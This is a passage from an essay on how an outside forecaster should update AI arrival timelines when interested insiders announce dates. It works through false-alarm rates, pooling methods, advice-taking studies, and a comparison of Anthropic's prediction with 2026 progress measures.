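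| 2% | 40 | 43 of 54 | 19 of 946 | 43 out of 62, or 69% |

The same announcement can therefore justify almost no change or a very large one, depending mostly on the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates in the table differ by a factor of thirty, whereas raising the 80% to 100% would increase each likelihood ratio by only a quarter.

Complete deference is the special case of this calculation in which the false-alarm rate is about 4.6%, which makes the posterior equal the party's own 50%. With a lower rate, as in the bottom row, the forecaster becomes more confident than the party. That would make sense only if the party were unusually cautious, so that events it gave a 50% chance usually happened.

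#### Whose likelihood ratio?

The informed party's evidence is weaker by the time it reaches the outside forecaster. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024) makes a similar point about courts. A juror and a forensic expert each have their own prior and likelihood ratio. The juror should treat the expert's opinion as an input to his own ratio rather than simply adopt the expert's, and his ratio should also allow for the chance that the expert is wrong.

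Whether one adopts the forecast or treats it as evidence can make a big difference. Suppose a laboratory result has a 75% chance of occurring if the machine will be built within three years and a 3% chance if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 25. Somebody who saw the result would raise their probability that the machine will be built within three years from 5.4% to about 59%. The outside forecaster only hears the party report the result, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the party would report it even if it hadn't occurred, whether by mistake or on purpose. The report's likelihood ratio is then only about 6, which raises his probability from 5.4% to 26%. The ratio is lower because the real result is so rare when the machine is more than three years away that most reports of it in that case would be false.

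#### A rule for when the numbers are vague

Few people could say exactly how likely a company is to make every possible announcement. Genest and Schervish therefore studied what a listener can do with less. Valsecchi gives one of their rules:

> posterior = prior + λ × (x − Z)

Here x is the party's announced probability, Z is the probability the listener expected, on average, to hear from it, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly he thinks the party's number tracks the truth. He responds only to the difference between x and Z. If λ is 1 and Z equals his prior, he defers completely and adopts x.

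Suppose the outside forecaster knows companies tend to be optimistic and had expected the party to say 30% on average. Its 50% is then only 20 points higher than he expected. λ can't be more than 0.18, because otherwise an announcement of 0% would push his probability below zero. Under this rule, the 50% announcement can raise his probability from 5.4% to at most 9%.

### How often would the party say this anyway?

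The forecaster can't look up the party's false-alarm rate, but the party's past predictions are the most direct evidence of it. Suppose a maker announced "three years" in eight of ten earlier years, and no machine arrived within three years of any of those announcements. Its false-alarm rate is then about 80%. If it would also have an 80% chance of making the claim when the machine really was close, its next announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the forecaster should stay at 5.4%. Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving Teslas came to resemble this pattern.

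A party that sometimes lengthens its timeline deserves more attention, because its date evidently depends on what it learns. The AI Futures Project moved its median dates later after 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. An organization that wanted to announce an early date regardless of the evidence would have had no reason to move its dates later, though the revisions don't show that its dates are right.

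Other people who have seen the same work can help check the forecast if their interests differ from the company's. A former engineer who has sold her shares and still predicts three years has less reason to exaggerate than her old employer. A claim is also less likely to be a false alarm if the company has spent money on it, as it did with the factory lease.

The false-alarm rate also rises if the forecaster hears only the boldest prediction from several companies. Suppose that ten companies are working on the machine and each has a 20% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will say "three years" even when the machine is still far off. If the forecaster is told only that a well-informed company expects the machine in three years, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.1, and the posterior from 19% to 6%.

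Several leading AI companies have reasons to announce early dates and have done so. The chance that at least one of them would predict powerful AI within a few years, even if it was not coming, was surely well above 2%. Anthropic's prediction, considered only as an announcement, therefore probably had a likelihood ratio far below 40. A ratio between 1.3 and 4 seems more plausible, though nobody has measured it.

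It is best to choose the false-alarm rate before doing the calculation, and if possible before hearing the claim. Otherwise, a forecaster who dislikes an answer of 19% can persuade himself that the rate is 60%, which brings the answer back to 7%.

### Several insiders, one source

Suppose that three of the party's engineers separately tell the outside forecaster that the machine is three years away, and he gives each statement a likelihood ratio of 4. If they reached their views from different evidence and their errors are unrelated, the combined ratio is 64 and his probability rises to nearly 80%. If all three are repeating what the chief engineer said at a staff meeting, the combined ratio is still 4 and his probability rises only to 19%.

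Real cases are usually somewhere in between. Worsnip reports Alvin Goldman's argument that a source who would repeat another's opinion whatever it was adds no further evidence. Jennifer Lackey replies that experts rarely do this, because they check at least some of each other's work and decide what is worth repeating. If the second and third engineers had each checked the chief's reasoning a little, their statements might each have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio would then be 9 and the probability about 34%.

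The outside forecaster could ask whether the other engineers would have agreed with the chief engineer even if he had been wrong. If so, their agreement adds no evidence. Amodei and Clark founded Anthropic together and have presumably discussed their short timelines many times, so Clark's agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be.

Opinions can also spread among people who are all reasoning sensibly, in what economists call an information cascade. In a simple example, several forecasters each have some private evidence about whether the machine will come soon or late. Each one's evidence is right two times in three, and they initially consider "soon" and "late" equally likely. They announce their best guesses in turn, going by their own evidence if everything else is evenly balanced.

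If the first two say "soon", the third should say it too, even if his own evidence points to "late", because their two pieces of evidence outweigh his one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's announcement, so he is in the same position, as is everyone after him. If twenty forecasters say "soon", only the first two announcements contain any information, and their combined likelihood ratio is 4. A listener who takes all twenty to be independent will calculate a ratio of over a million. If the machine is coming late, there is a one in nine chance that the first two announcements will be wrong and everyone after them will repeat the mistake.

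People who care about their reputations have another reason to agree with others. Valsecchi describes a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which an expert ignores his own evidence and copies the expert before him, because being wrong is less embarrassing when others are wrong too.

Timelines for AI may have spread in this way. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that only a small fraction of the people who report timelines have worked out their own, and that everyone may be updating on everyone else when all the knowledge comes from the same ten or so people. This would make them too confident, because they would think they had more evidence than they did. Groups of people who often talk to each other could also converge on a date for no good reason. This is a suspicion, not a measurement, but a survey of people's median dates wouldn't reveal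 the problem.

#### Reporting two numbers

Forecasters can reduce this double counting by reporting two probabilities. The first, an independent impression, can use facts and arguments that other people have provided but gives no weight to their opinions. The second, an all-things-considered view, gives weight to those opinions as well. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the outside forecaster could report an independent impression of 5% and an all-things-considered view of 19%, and explain that the difference comes entirely from the informed party's announcement.

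Suppose the outside forecaster reported only his 19%, and a colleague with the same prior had also moved to 19% after hearing the announcement. She might treat his figure as independent confirmation of the announcement. If she gave it a likelihood ratio of 4 as well, she would go to 48%, although neither of them had learned anything except that the party had made its claim. If he also reported that his own reading of the evidence was still 5%, she would realize that his 19% reflected the announcement she had already counted.

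The outside forecaster should use his all-things-considered view when he decides whether to build a plant that the machine would make worthless. In a discussion or survey, his independent impression is usually more useful to others, because it is the only part they can't get directly from the better-informed party. He can never separate the two perfectly. After he has heard "three years" repeated for months, his supposedly independent date may have moved closer to it, and he may not know what he would have thought otherwise.

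Many people have no independent impression of their own, and they can say whom they are deferring to. *When reporting AI timelines* suggests some wordings. One person might say that they put their own numbers into a published model after half an hour's thought and haven't checked all its assumptions. Another might say they defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the subject most, and a third that they have no view and no idea whom to trust. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and others like him at METR and Redwood Research, so anyone who still defers to her is partly deferring to them.

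## How far should the longer forecast move?

If the outside forecaster puts the informed party's false-alarm rate at 20%, its announcement raises his probability of a machine within three years from 5.4% to 18.5%. He also needs probabilities for five, ten and thirty years. To get them, he can change the three-year probability and keep the rest of his timeline in proportion, average his timeline with the party's, or multiply the two. These methods give quite different answers, even when he trusts the party equally in each case.

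### Changing one number

The outside forecaster used to put 94.6% of his probability on dates more than three years away, and now he puts 81.5% there. The smallest revision that fits this change is to multiply the probability of every date beyond three years by 81.5/94.6, or about 0.86, and the probability of every earlier date by 18.5/5.4, or about 3.4. His median then moves from 15 years to 12.2, but the probability he gives to a wait of more than 30 years falls only from 24% to 21%.

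This update is right if the announcement is evidence only about whether the machine will arrive within three years. That assumption is odd because it makes the probability of arrival on the new timeline drop from about 12.5% a year just before the three-year mark to about 3% a year just after it. A party with good evidence for a machine in three years surely has some evidence for a machine in three and a half, so this method probably moves the median too little.

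### Averaging the two timelines

In a mixture, the forecaster gives the informed party's timeline a weight w, between 0 and 1, and his own timeline the rest. For every date t:

> P(machine by t) = w × P(informed party, by t) + (1 − w) × P(outside forecaster, by t)

With a weight of 0.2, for example, the chance within five years is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 14%, or about 27%. The table also shows the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the timelines.

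| Timeline | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Median | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forecaster's original | 5% | 14% | 15 years | 24% |
| One number changed | 18.5% | 26% | 12.2 years | 21% |
| Mixture, weight 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 13.1 years | 22% |
| Mixture, weight 0.2 | 14% | 27% | 11.0 years | 20% |
| Mixture, weight 0.5 | 28% | 47% | 5.5 years | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool, weight 0.1 | 9% | 22% | 10.3 years | 12% |
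| Logarithmic pool, weight 0.2 | 13% | 30% | 7.8 years | 6% |
| Logarithmic pool, weight 0.5 | 28% | 55% | 4.6 years | 0.5% |

If the outside forecaster mixes the better-informed party's forecast with his own, giving it a small weight changes the probability of early dates much more than that of late dates. A weight of 0.1 nearly doubles the chance of a machine within three years but moves the median by less than two years. The late tail shrinks in proportion to the weight he keeps on his own forecast, so giving the other forecast a weight of 0.2 reduces the tail from 24% to about 19%.

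With a weight of 0.2, the mode (the single most likely date) moves from 5.5 years away to about 2.4, while the median is still 11 years away.

### Multiplying them

A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average. If f is the probability density of a timeline, meaning the probability per year around each date, the pooled density is:

> f(t) = c × f(informed party, t)^w × f(outside forecaster, t)^(1 − w)

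The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with two weather forecasters. One gives sun, cloud and rain chances of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Multiplying each pair and taking the square root gives 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. An equal mixture would give 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

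The logarithmic pool of two lognormals is another lognormal. The log of its median is a weighted average of the two log medians, with each forecast weighted in proportion to its nominal weight divided by the square of its log standard deviation. If the informed party has a nominal weight of 0.2, this gives 0.2/0.36, or 0.56, for the party and 0.8/1, or 0.8, for the outside forecaster. The party therefore has about 41% of the influence on the median, twice its nominal weight, because its distribution is narrower.

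The pool gives a party more influence the more confident it is, whether or not that confidence is justified. If the party kept its median of three years but claimed to be twice as sure, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, and its weight stayed at 0.2, the pool's median would fall from 7.8 years to 4.6. The mixture's median would barely move, from 11.0 years to 10.9. This is a serious drawback of the pool, because people who forecast from their own plans tend to be overconfident.

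The logarithmic pool also shrinks the late tail much more than the mixture does. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a mixture to a logical "or" and a logarithmic pool to a logical "and". A mixture keeps any outcome that at least one side considers plausible, while a logarithmic pool favors outcomes that both sides consider plausible. If either side gives an outcome zero probability, so does the pool. The informed party puts less than 0.01% on a wait of more than 30 years, which is close to zero, so the pool leaves only 6% there, compared with 20% for the mixture.

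### When does each method fit?

A mixture fits when one of two models is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. Suppose the party's three-year forecast depends on a new engine working at full size. The party's timeline is about right if the engine works, and the outside forecaster's is about right if it doesn't and everyone has to return to the old methods. In this case the mixture formula is the law of total probability, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also uses to combine the forecasts of several statistical models.

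A logarithmic pool is suitable when both timelines are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If two bathroom scales show 60 and 70 kilos for the same person, that person most likely weighs something in between. The machine's date might be like this if both sides are estimating the same remaining work and each has made scattered errors.

The two methods differ most clearly around seven years from now, when neither side considers the machine's arrival especially likely. The outside forecaster gives it a probability of about 4.3% a year then, and the informed party about 3.5%. With a weight of 0.2 on the informed party's forecast, the mixture gives 4.1%, while the logarithmic pool gives 6.6%, more than either forecast. The higher figure makes sense if the forecasts are two noisy readings, since the truth is probably between them, but not if the date depends on whether the engine works.

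Neyman's best argument for the logarithmic pool is an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw a monster. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two. An equal mixture of their forecasts gives the third bed only about a 50% chance, which is obviously too low. A logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, because a bed that either expert has nearly ruled out remains unlikely in the combined forecast.

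Whether the informed party's near-zero chance of a long wait deserves the same weight depends on where it came from. If the party has shown that no known obstacle could take thirty years, it has in effect checked for causes of a long wait. In the running example, though, the tiny number comes from the thin tail of a lognormal curve, which was assumed only for convenience. It would be a mistake for the outside forecaster to cut three quarters of their late tail on that basis.

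Another problem with the logarithmic pool is that its result depends on whether the forecaster pools full timelines or only the answers to a single question. Suppose the two answers to "will the machine arrive within three years?" are 5.4% and 50%. If he pools only those answers, a weight of 0.2 gives 9%. If he pools the two full timelines with the same weight and then reads off the chance within three years, he gets 13%. A mixture gives 14% both ways.

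#### Averaging evidence or adding it up

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* recommends the logarithmic pool when the experts have certainly seen different data. But Neyman points out that if the weights add up to one, the pool only averages the strength of their evidence. The two engineers who each saw a different successful test should end up at 94%, but either kind of averaging would leave them at 80%.

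If the outside forecaster and the party had used entirely separate evidence, and each had stated its margin of error honestly, the forecaster could multiply the two probability curves instead of averaging them. The combined forecast would have a median of 4.6 years and an 80% interval of about 2.4 to 9 years. Few pairs of forecasters come close to meeting those conditions. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) shows that information the experts share reduces how far the combined forecast should go beyond their average, and can even mean that it should stop short of the average. Forecasters of powerful AI all read the same test results, so multiplying their curves would count much of that evidence twice.

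#### How the two methods perform

Both methods come with a modest guarantee. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Razafindralambo and colleagues proved that, with equal weights, the combined forecast's log score is never worse than the average of the individual log scores, whatever happens. Of the family of averages they considered, only those from the geometric to the arithmetic have this guarantee.

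Suppose the machine arrives after exactly 20 years. The outside forecaster's probability density at that date was 1.9% a year and the informed party's was 0.02%, so a forecast with their average log score would have had a density of 0.2%. The equal-weight mixture had 1.0% and the logarithmic pool 0.4%, so both scored better than the average but worse than the outside forecaster alone. Combining forecasts protects against having chosen the worse one but doesn't guarantee a score as good as the better one's.

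A mixture of two different, perfectly calibrated forecasts is too spread out to be calibrated itself, according to a proof by Stephen Hora cited in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). But Hora also found that a mixture of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than its parts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). If the overconfident experts give similar forecasts, though, the mixture may stay overconfident. *Locking and Quacking* (2023) objects that mixtures usually have several peaks, which makes them hard to interpret, whereas a logarithmic pool of ordinary single-peaked curves keeps one peak. The two timelines in the running example overlap enough that their mixtures in the table have only one peak.

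Neyman reports that logarithmic pools have typically done better than mixtures on real data, but that doesn't settle how to combine two forecasts when one forecaster has a commercial interest. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the field and found no consensus on the best method. For a single early date from an interested party, the mixture seems safer, because the disagreement is often about which account of the technology is right and because a mixture doesn't give the party extra influence for sounding sure.

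### What the weight means

In a mixture, a weight of 0.2 means a 20% chance that the party's timeline is the better one to use. People easily confuse this with a 20% chance that the machine will arrive by the party's date. The party's own timeline gives only a 50% chance of arrival by that date, and the outside forecaster's gives 5%, so a weight of 0.2 produces a combined chance of 14%. To get a 20% chance, the forecaster would need a weight of about 0.33.

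Someone who says "I think there's a one in five chance that they're right" could mean either. The two readings give medians of 11 and about 8.5 years, so it is worth asking which one they mean.

The outside forecaster can also calculate what weight on the party's forecast would produce the 18.5% he got by treating the announcement as evidence. A mixture gives 18.5% within three years with a weight of about 0.29, and its median is 9.0 years. A logarithmic pool requires about 0.31, and its median is 6.2 years. Changing the one number gave a median of 12.2 years. All three timelines reflect the same trust in the party at the three-year mark, but their medians differ by up to six years, so a forecaster who reports a revised median should also report how he got it.

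#### Where could a weight come from?

If the evidence could be counted, the counts would determine the weights. Lichtendahl and colleagues work through a case like this. Suppose both sides are estimating the chance that the engine will pass its next test, and both considered every success rate equally likely before any tests. The better-informed party has watched eight tests, all successful, and says 90%. The outside forecaster has watched two others, one successful, and says 50%. Someone who had watched all ten tests, with nine successes, would say 83%.

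The formula gives about 83% without anyone seeing the test results. It gives the party's 90% a weight of 10/12 and the forecaster's 50% a weight of 4/12, then subtracts 2/12 of the original 50%, because both estimates already include that starting point and it should count only once. The party gets more weight because it has more evidence. A plain average would give 70%.

Nobody can count the evidence about a new technology's date so neatly. Another approach, called stacking, is to choose the weights that would have predicted past outcomes best. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) tested it on simulated data where none of the candidate models was true. With moderate or large samples, stacking predicted better than the usual approach of weighting each model by the probability that it is the true one. It is probably normal for no candidate to be true, since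 the machine's real prospects may match neither timeline. But stacking needs a series of past outcomes, which a single machine can't provide.

The outside forecaster has to judge how often the party's account would hold up better than his own in a dispute like this one. Since the past cases don't give a usable rate, he should try several weights for the party's forecast and see whether his plans change.

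### Discounting for a poor record

The weight reflects doubt about whose timeline is better. If the party has a record of giving dates that are too early, the forecaster should correct its timeline for that bias before averaging it with his own.

Suppose the party has given ten earlier events a 50% chance each, and only two of them happened. On this record alone, the forecaster would read its 50% as 20%. But ten cases aren't many, and some of the misses may have been bad luck. He might therefore treat his initial assumption, that 50% means 50%, as worth another ten cases in which five events happened. Together, the real and assumed cases give seven events out of twenty, so he would read the party's 50% as 35%.

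He then has to move the rest of the party's timeline to match. If he keeps the timeline's log standard deviation at 0.6, a 35% chance within three years implies a median of 3.8 years, and a 20% chance implies a median of 5.0 years. The second median is about 1.7 times the party's own, close to the factor of 1.6 that would have corrected the thesis students' predictions.

| How the forecaster reads the party's 50% | Party's corrected median | Mixture at weight 0.2: within 3 years | Mixture at weight 0.2: median |
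|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 years | 14% | 11.0 years |
| 35% | 3.8 years | 11% | 11.2 years |
| 20% | 5.0 years | 8% | 11.5 years |

The discount greatly affects the probabilities for the next few years but barely moves the median, because even the corrected timeline puts most of its probability within ten years. The mixture's median depends mainly on the weight. A firm deciding whether to prepare for an early machine should therefore look closely at the record, while one that plans around the median should focus on the weight.

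The outside forecaster mixes the corrected 20% with his own timeline because he has some information of his own and can't be sure that the old record applies to the new machine. If he had no information of his own and the correction made the party's timeline calibrated, he should adopt the 20% outright.

He should also avoid counting the same failures against the party twice. If he has already used them to correct its dates, he shouldn't also use them to give the party less weight, unless they show that its dates carry no information at all. He shouldn't apply this discount to the 18.5% either, because the false-alarm rate used to calculate it already reflects the party's record.

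Cooke's method, a well-known system, instead weights experts by their record. As McAndrew and colleagues describe it, experts give probability distributions for quantities whose true values are known, and those whose distributions best match the facts get the most weight. An expert who does badly enough gets a weight of zero. The method could therefore discard forecasts from people with a steady bias, such as the thesis students, even though their predictions were useful once corrected.

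People may also discount an adviser too heavily. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. After one well-known wrong forecast, people could trust an informed party less than its whole record warrants.

### Should the new timeline simply be broad?

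The outside forecaster may have heard from many informed people who disagree, as anyone who follows AI has. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that when experts persistently disagree, forecasters should hold a broad timeline rather than a short or long one.

Ord gives two reasons for keeping a timeline broad. First, a narrow timeline gives very little chance that some of one's equals see things more clearly, although among equals this happens about half the time. These people also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. Second, many of the experts have broad timelines. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each published a timeline for AI that could replace 99% of the remote jobs of the day. The medians were far apart, but the curves had the same general shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlapped a good deal. Ord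 thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. Erdil has since moved his timeline earlier.

Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He draws advice for careers and planning from this forecast, but the argument about belief doesn't depend on that advice.

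The obvious objection to Ord's argument is that it gives weak arguments as much weight as strong ones. Experts can disagree for decades because the question is hard, or because one side keeps ignoring a decisive point, like the party that forgot to allow time for a test plant. In the second case, the forecaster should correct the mistake rather than widen the interval to include the wrong answer. Weighting experts equally also makes the result depend on who counts as an expert, since anyone could broaden the mixture by adding one more person with an extreme view.

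The running example shows how much this objection matters. With equal weights, the mixture's 80% interval runs from about 1.7 to 35 years. With a weight of 0.2 on the informed party, it runs from 2.4 to 47 years, and with a weight of 0.8, from 1.5 to 15. All three intervals are broad. The interval becomes narrow only when the party's weight approaches 0.9, where it runs from 1.4 to 9 years. So a forecaster can favor one side's arguments by four to one and still end up with the kind of broad timeline Ord argues for. To avoid his conclusion, a forecaster has to be nearly certain which side is right, and the past cases give little reason for such certainty.

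The objection counts more against equal weights than against broad timelines. Ord's argument is compatible with giving more weight to the better-supported forecast, and the forecaster should do so. Timelines are broad whether the shorter forecast gets a weight of 0.2 or 0.8, but the median is 11 years in the first case and under four in the second.

Relying on both of Ord's reasons may also count the same uncertainty twice. By Hora's proof, a mixture of the experts' broad timelines would be too broad if each were already well calibrated. This wouldn't apply if the experts were overconfident, as people usually are when they predict the dates of their own projects. But a forecaster whose sources already give fifty-year intervals has less need to widen his own further.

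Deferring to other experts can add probability to both earlier and later dates. One reader of the essay, who put an even chance on AI research being fully automated within five years, replied that deferring made their timeline only a bit wider, moved the median somewhat later, and raised their chance of very early dates.

### How far do people actually move?

Psychologists have measured how much people revise their estimates after hearing someone else's. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is how far the participant moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the gap between that estimate and the participant's first one. It is 0 for someone who ignores the adviser and 1 for someone who adopts the adviser's number.

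People move less than they should. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that participants gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and many later experiments have found the same. On average, people move about 39% of the way toward the advice, or about 48% if they believe it is good and 32% if they believe it is poor.

Two equally accurate people whose errors are unrelated would do best to meet halfway. *Context of advice*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, gives the general rule of weighting each estimate by its precision. If the adviser's typical error is half the participant's, the best weight on the advice is 0.8. Moving 48% of the way toward a real expert is therefore probably too little.

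People usually can't measure how much better the adviser is, but a rough guess may be enough. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) compared three strategies: averaging the two estimates, choosing the one that seems better, and weighting them by a rough guess at each person's ability. Rough weighting often beat averaging, and it beat choosing even more often. An outside forecaster who guesses a weight of 0.3 when 0.4 would have been best may still do better than one who chooses one of the two estimates.

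The average also doesn't show how individuals respond. If one person ignores the advice and another moves 80% of the way, the average is 40%, though neither person moved 40%. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted over 100,000 observations from 49 experiments by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some experiments more people declined than compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare.

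These percentages measure how far an estimate moves toward the advice, which is different from the weight the advice gets in a mixture. If the outside forecaster moved 39% of the way from 15 years to 3, his new median would be 10.3 years, and a mixture gives that median when the shorter forecast has a weight of only about 0.23. A mixture weight of 0.5 moves his median 79% of the way. Someone who read that good advice should get a weight of at least 0.5, and used that number in the mixture formula, would therefore move much further than the experiments support.

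The experiments also leave out the main reason to distrust the informed party, its stake in being believed, because the adviser is usually an anonymous stranger with nothing to gain. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a later chapter of the same thesis, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that trusting too much can do them serious harm outside the laboratory. Discounting advice may lose a few points in an experiment and still be sensible when the adviser is raising money. The forecaster can allow for that motive through the false-alarm rate or a correction for the party's record, and then he doesn't need to discount the party again by instinct.

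Instinct may be least reliable when the two forecasts are far apart. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. When they had several advisers, they seemed to drop the most distant opinions and average the rest. Discounting distant advice is risky when the adviser is better informed because, as Elga argued, the distance alone doesn't show who made the mistake.

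One partial remedy is to judge the advice before forming an opinion. Yaniv (2012) found that people who suspended their prior judgment were less biased toward their own view and more accurate. The outside forecaster has held his fifteen-year timeline too long to do this. He could instead give both sides' arguments to a colleague who has no timeline yet, without saying which side is his, and ask her how much weight each side should get.

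## How should the forecast change as the claimed date approaches and passes?

Suppose the outside forecaster mixes the two timelines, giving the informed party's a weight of 20%. He could wait three years to see whether the machine arrives, but he would learn very little in the first year, because even the informed party gives the machine only a 3% chance of arriving by then. If that year passes without a machine, the weight falls only to about 19.5%. To learn more, he has to work out what else each timeline implies about the first year and look for something on which the two differ.

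### Testing a three-year claim in the first year

He might ask about a half-size prototype. Suppose it has a 70% chance of working within a year if the party's timeline is right, and a 15% chance if his own is. If it works, the likelihood ratio is about 4.7, so the party's weight rises from 20% to 54%, and the mixture's median moves from 11 years after the original announcement to about five. If it doesn't work, the ratio is about 0.35, and the weight falls to 8%. A failed prototype after one year would be stronger evidence against the party's timeline than three years without a machine.

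The test works only because the two sides expect different results. As with the false-alarm rate, they should write down their probabilities beforehand, so neither can adjust them to suit the outcome.

Greenblatt tried to build a test like this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, about sixteen months before the date, he gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true. That already included some weight on the views of Amodei and others with very short timelines. He looked for intermediate predictions that Anthropic expected to come true but he didn't, and that would change his mind if they came true. He knew of only one that Anthropic had made, about AI-written code, so he reconstructed the rest.

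He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, which he thought roughly matched how Anthropic expected events to unfold. AI in October 2025 seemed to him about as capable as the scenario's AI in June 2025, which was 27 months before powerful AI arrives in the story. Anthropic's prediction left 17 months, so he compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time. He also assumed progress would be fairly smooth. If Anthropic was counting on a sudden breakthrough, missing the early milestones would be weaker evidence against its prediction.

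Greenblatt's own forecast mostly extended trends. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The trend pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026, while on the reconstructed schedule AI would be doing all of an AI company's research engineering by then. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt had already argued that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would need a breakthrough big enough to break the trend. He thought such breakthroughs happened closer to once a decade than once every couple of years.

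The table compares both forecasts with what happened. The speeds show how much AI helps research engineers. A speed of "1.8 times" means that AI is worth as much to the company as having all of them work 1.8 times as fast. The task lengths are for typical engineering jobs inside an AI company. Greenblatt thought these would be harder for AI than METR's tests, so he halved METR's figures.

| Date | Schedule reconstructed from Anthropic's prediction | Greenblatt's own forecast | Best evidence of what happened |
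|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times; day-long tasks | About 3-hour tasks | 1.6 times; tasks of 4 to 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times; two-week tasks | About 4-hour tasks | 1.75 times (Greenblatt) or 4 times (Anthropic's staff); tasks of at least 5 to 8 hours |
| September 2026 | About 5 times; tasks of many months | Tasks of 5 to 6 hours | Perhaps 3 to 5 times; no reliable task length |
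| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | 1.75 times; nearly day-long tasks | Apparently not yet, in early November |

Greenblatt's figures for March, June and September are interpolations. They assume that the task length doubled about every six months, from his starting value of 1.5 hours in October 2025 to eight hours in December 2026. The reconstructed schedule required it to double about every two months until March and then about once a month.

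### How did 2026 compare?

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Greenblatt later said the horizon was two to three times shorter on internal tasks, which gives four to six hours. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that research engineers at the leading companies were working about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast by the spring. Both the task length and the speedup were below Anthropic's reconstructed schedule for March, but the task length was well above Greenblatt's own forecast.

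Mythos Preview then had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure. By the spring, AI had therefore probably reached the task length Greenblatt had forecast for December. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated the speed-up for research engineers at about 1.75 times. He had forecast that same figure for the end of the year, so by his own estimates his forecast was about eight months too slow.

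AI still seems to have fallen well short of the two-week tasks scheduled for June. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd extrapolated from other test results to a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos. Half of that is 20 hours, and two weeks of work is about 80 hours. Greenblatt's forecast implied that the horizon would double between one and two times from October 2025 to June 2026, and the reconstructed schedule implied nearly six doublings. The actual number of doublings was probably between two and four.

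One impressive model can also be a poor guide to the trend. Todd considered four explanations for why Mythos was above trend: luck, an unusually large training run, general skills that make longer tasks easier, and faster research thanks to AI. He thought the first two most plausible. He also said in advance what to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases were above trend. A large training run would bring progress forward without making it permanently faster, so an early milestone reached that way should move a long-range forecast less than one caused by a lasting speedup.

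#### Which speed-up is right?

In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos multiplied their output by four. If that was right, Anthropic was already ahead of the schedule for June. The company thought the real figure was a bit lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Greenblatt believed that employees who had thought carefully about the question would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

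The disagreement matters because in April he said that if the true figure were four, his median would move from five years away to about two and a half. That median is for the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. To compare this with the schedule, one can use a formula Greenblatt gave in April. If AI makes a company's staff work X times as fast, he guesses that:

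> overall speed of AI progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below one because research also needs computing power for experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. By this formula, doubling the pace of progress requires staff to work about 5.3 times as fast. If AI was responsible for only half of the extra progress, the figure is about 2.8. These values are close to the September and June milestones and well above the 1.75 times he had forecast for December. But the exponent is a guess, and with others he considers somewhat plausible, doubling the pace would require staff to work anywhere from under 4 to over 20 times as fast.

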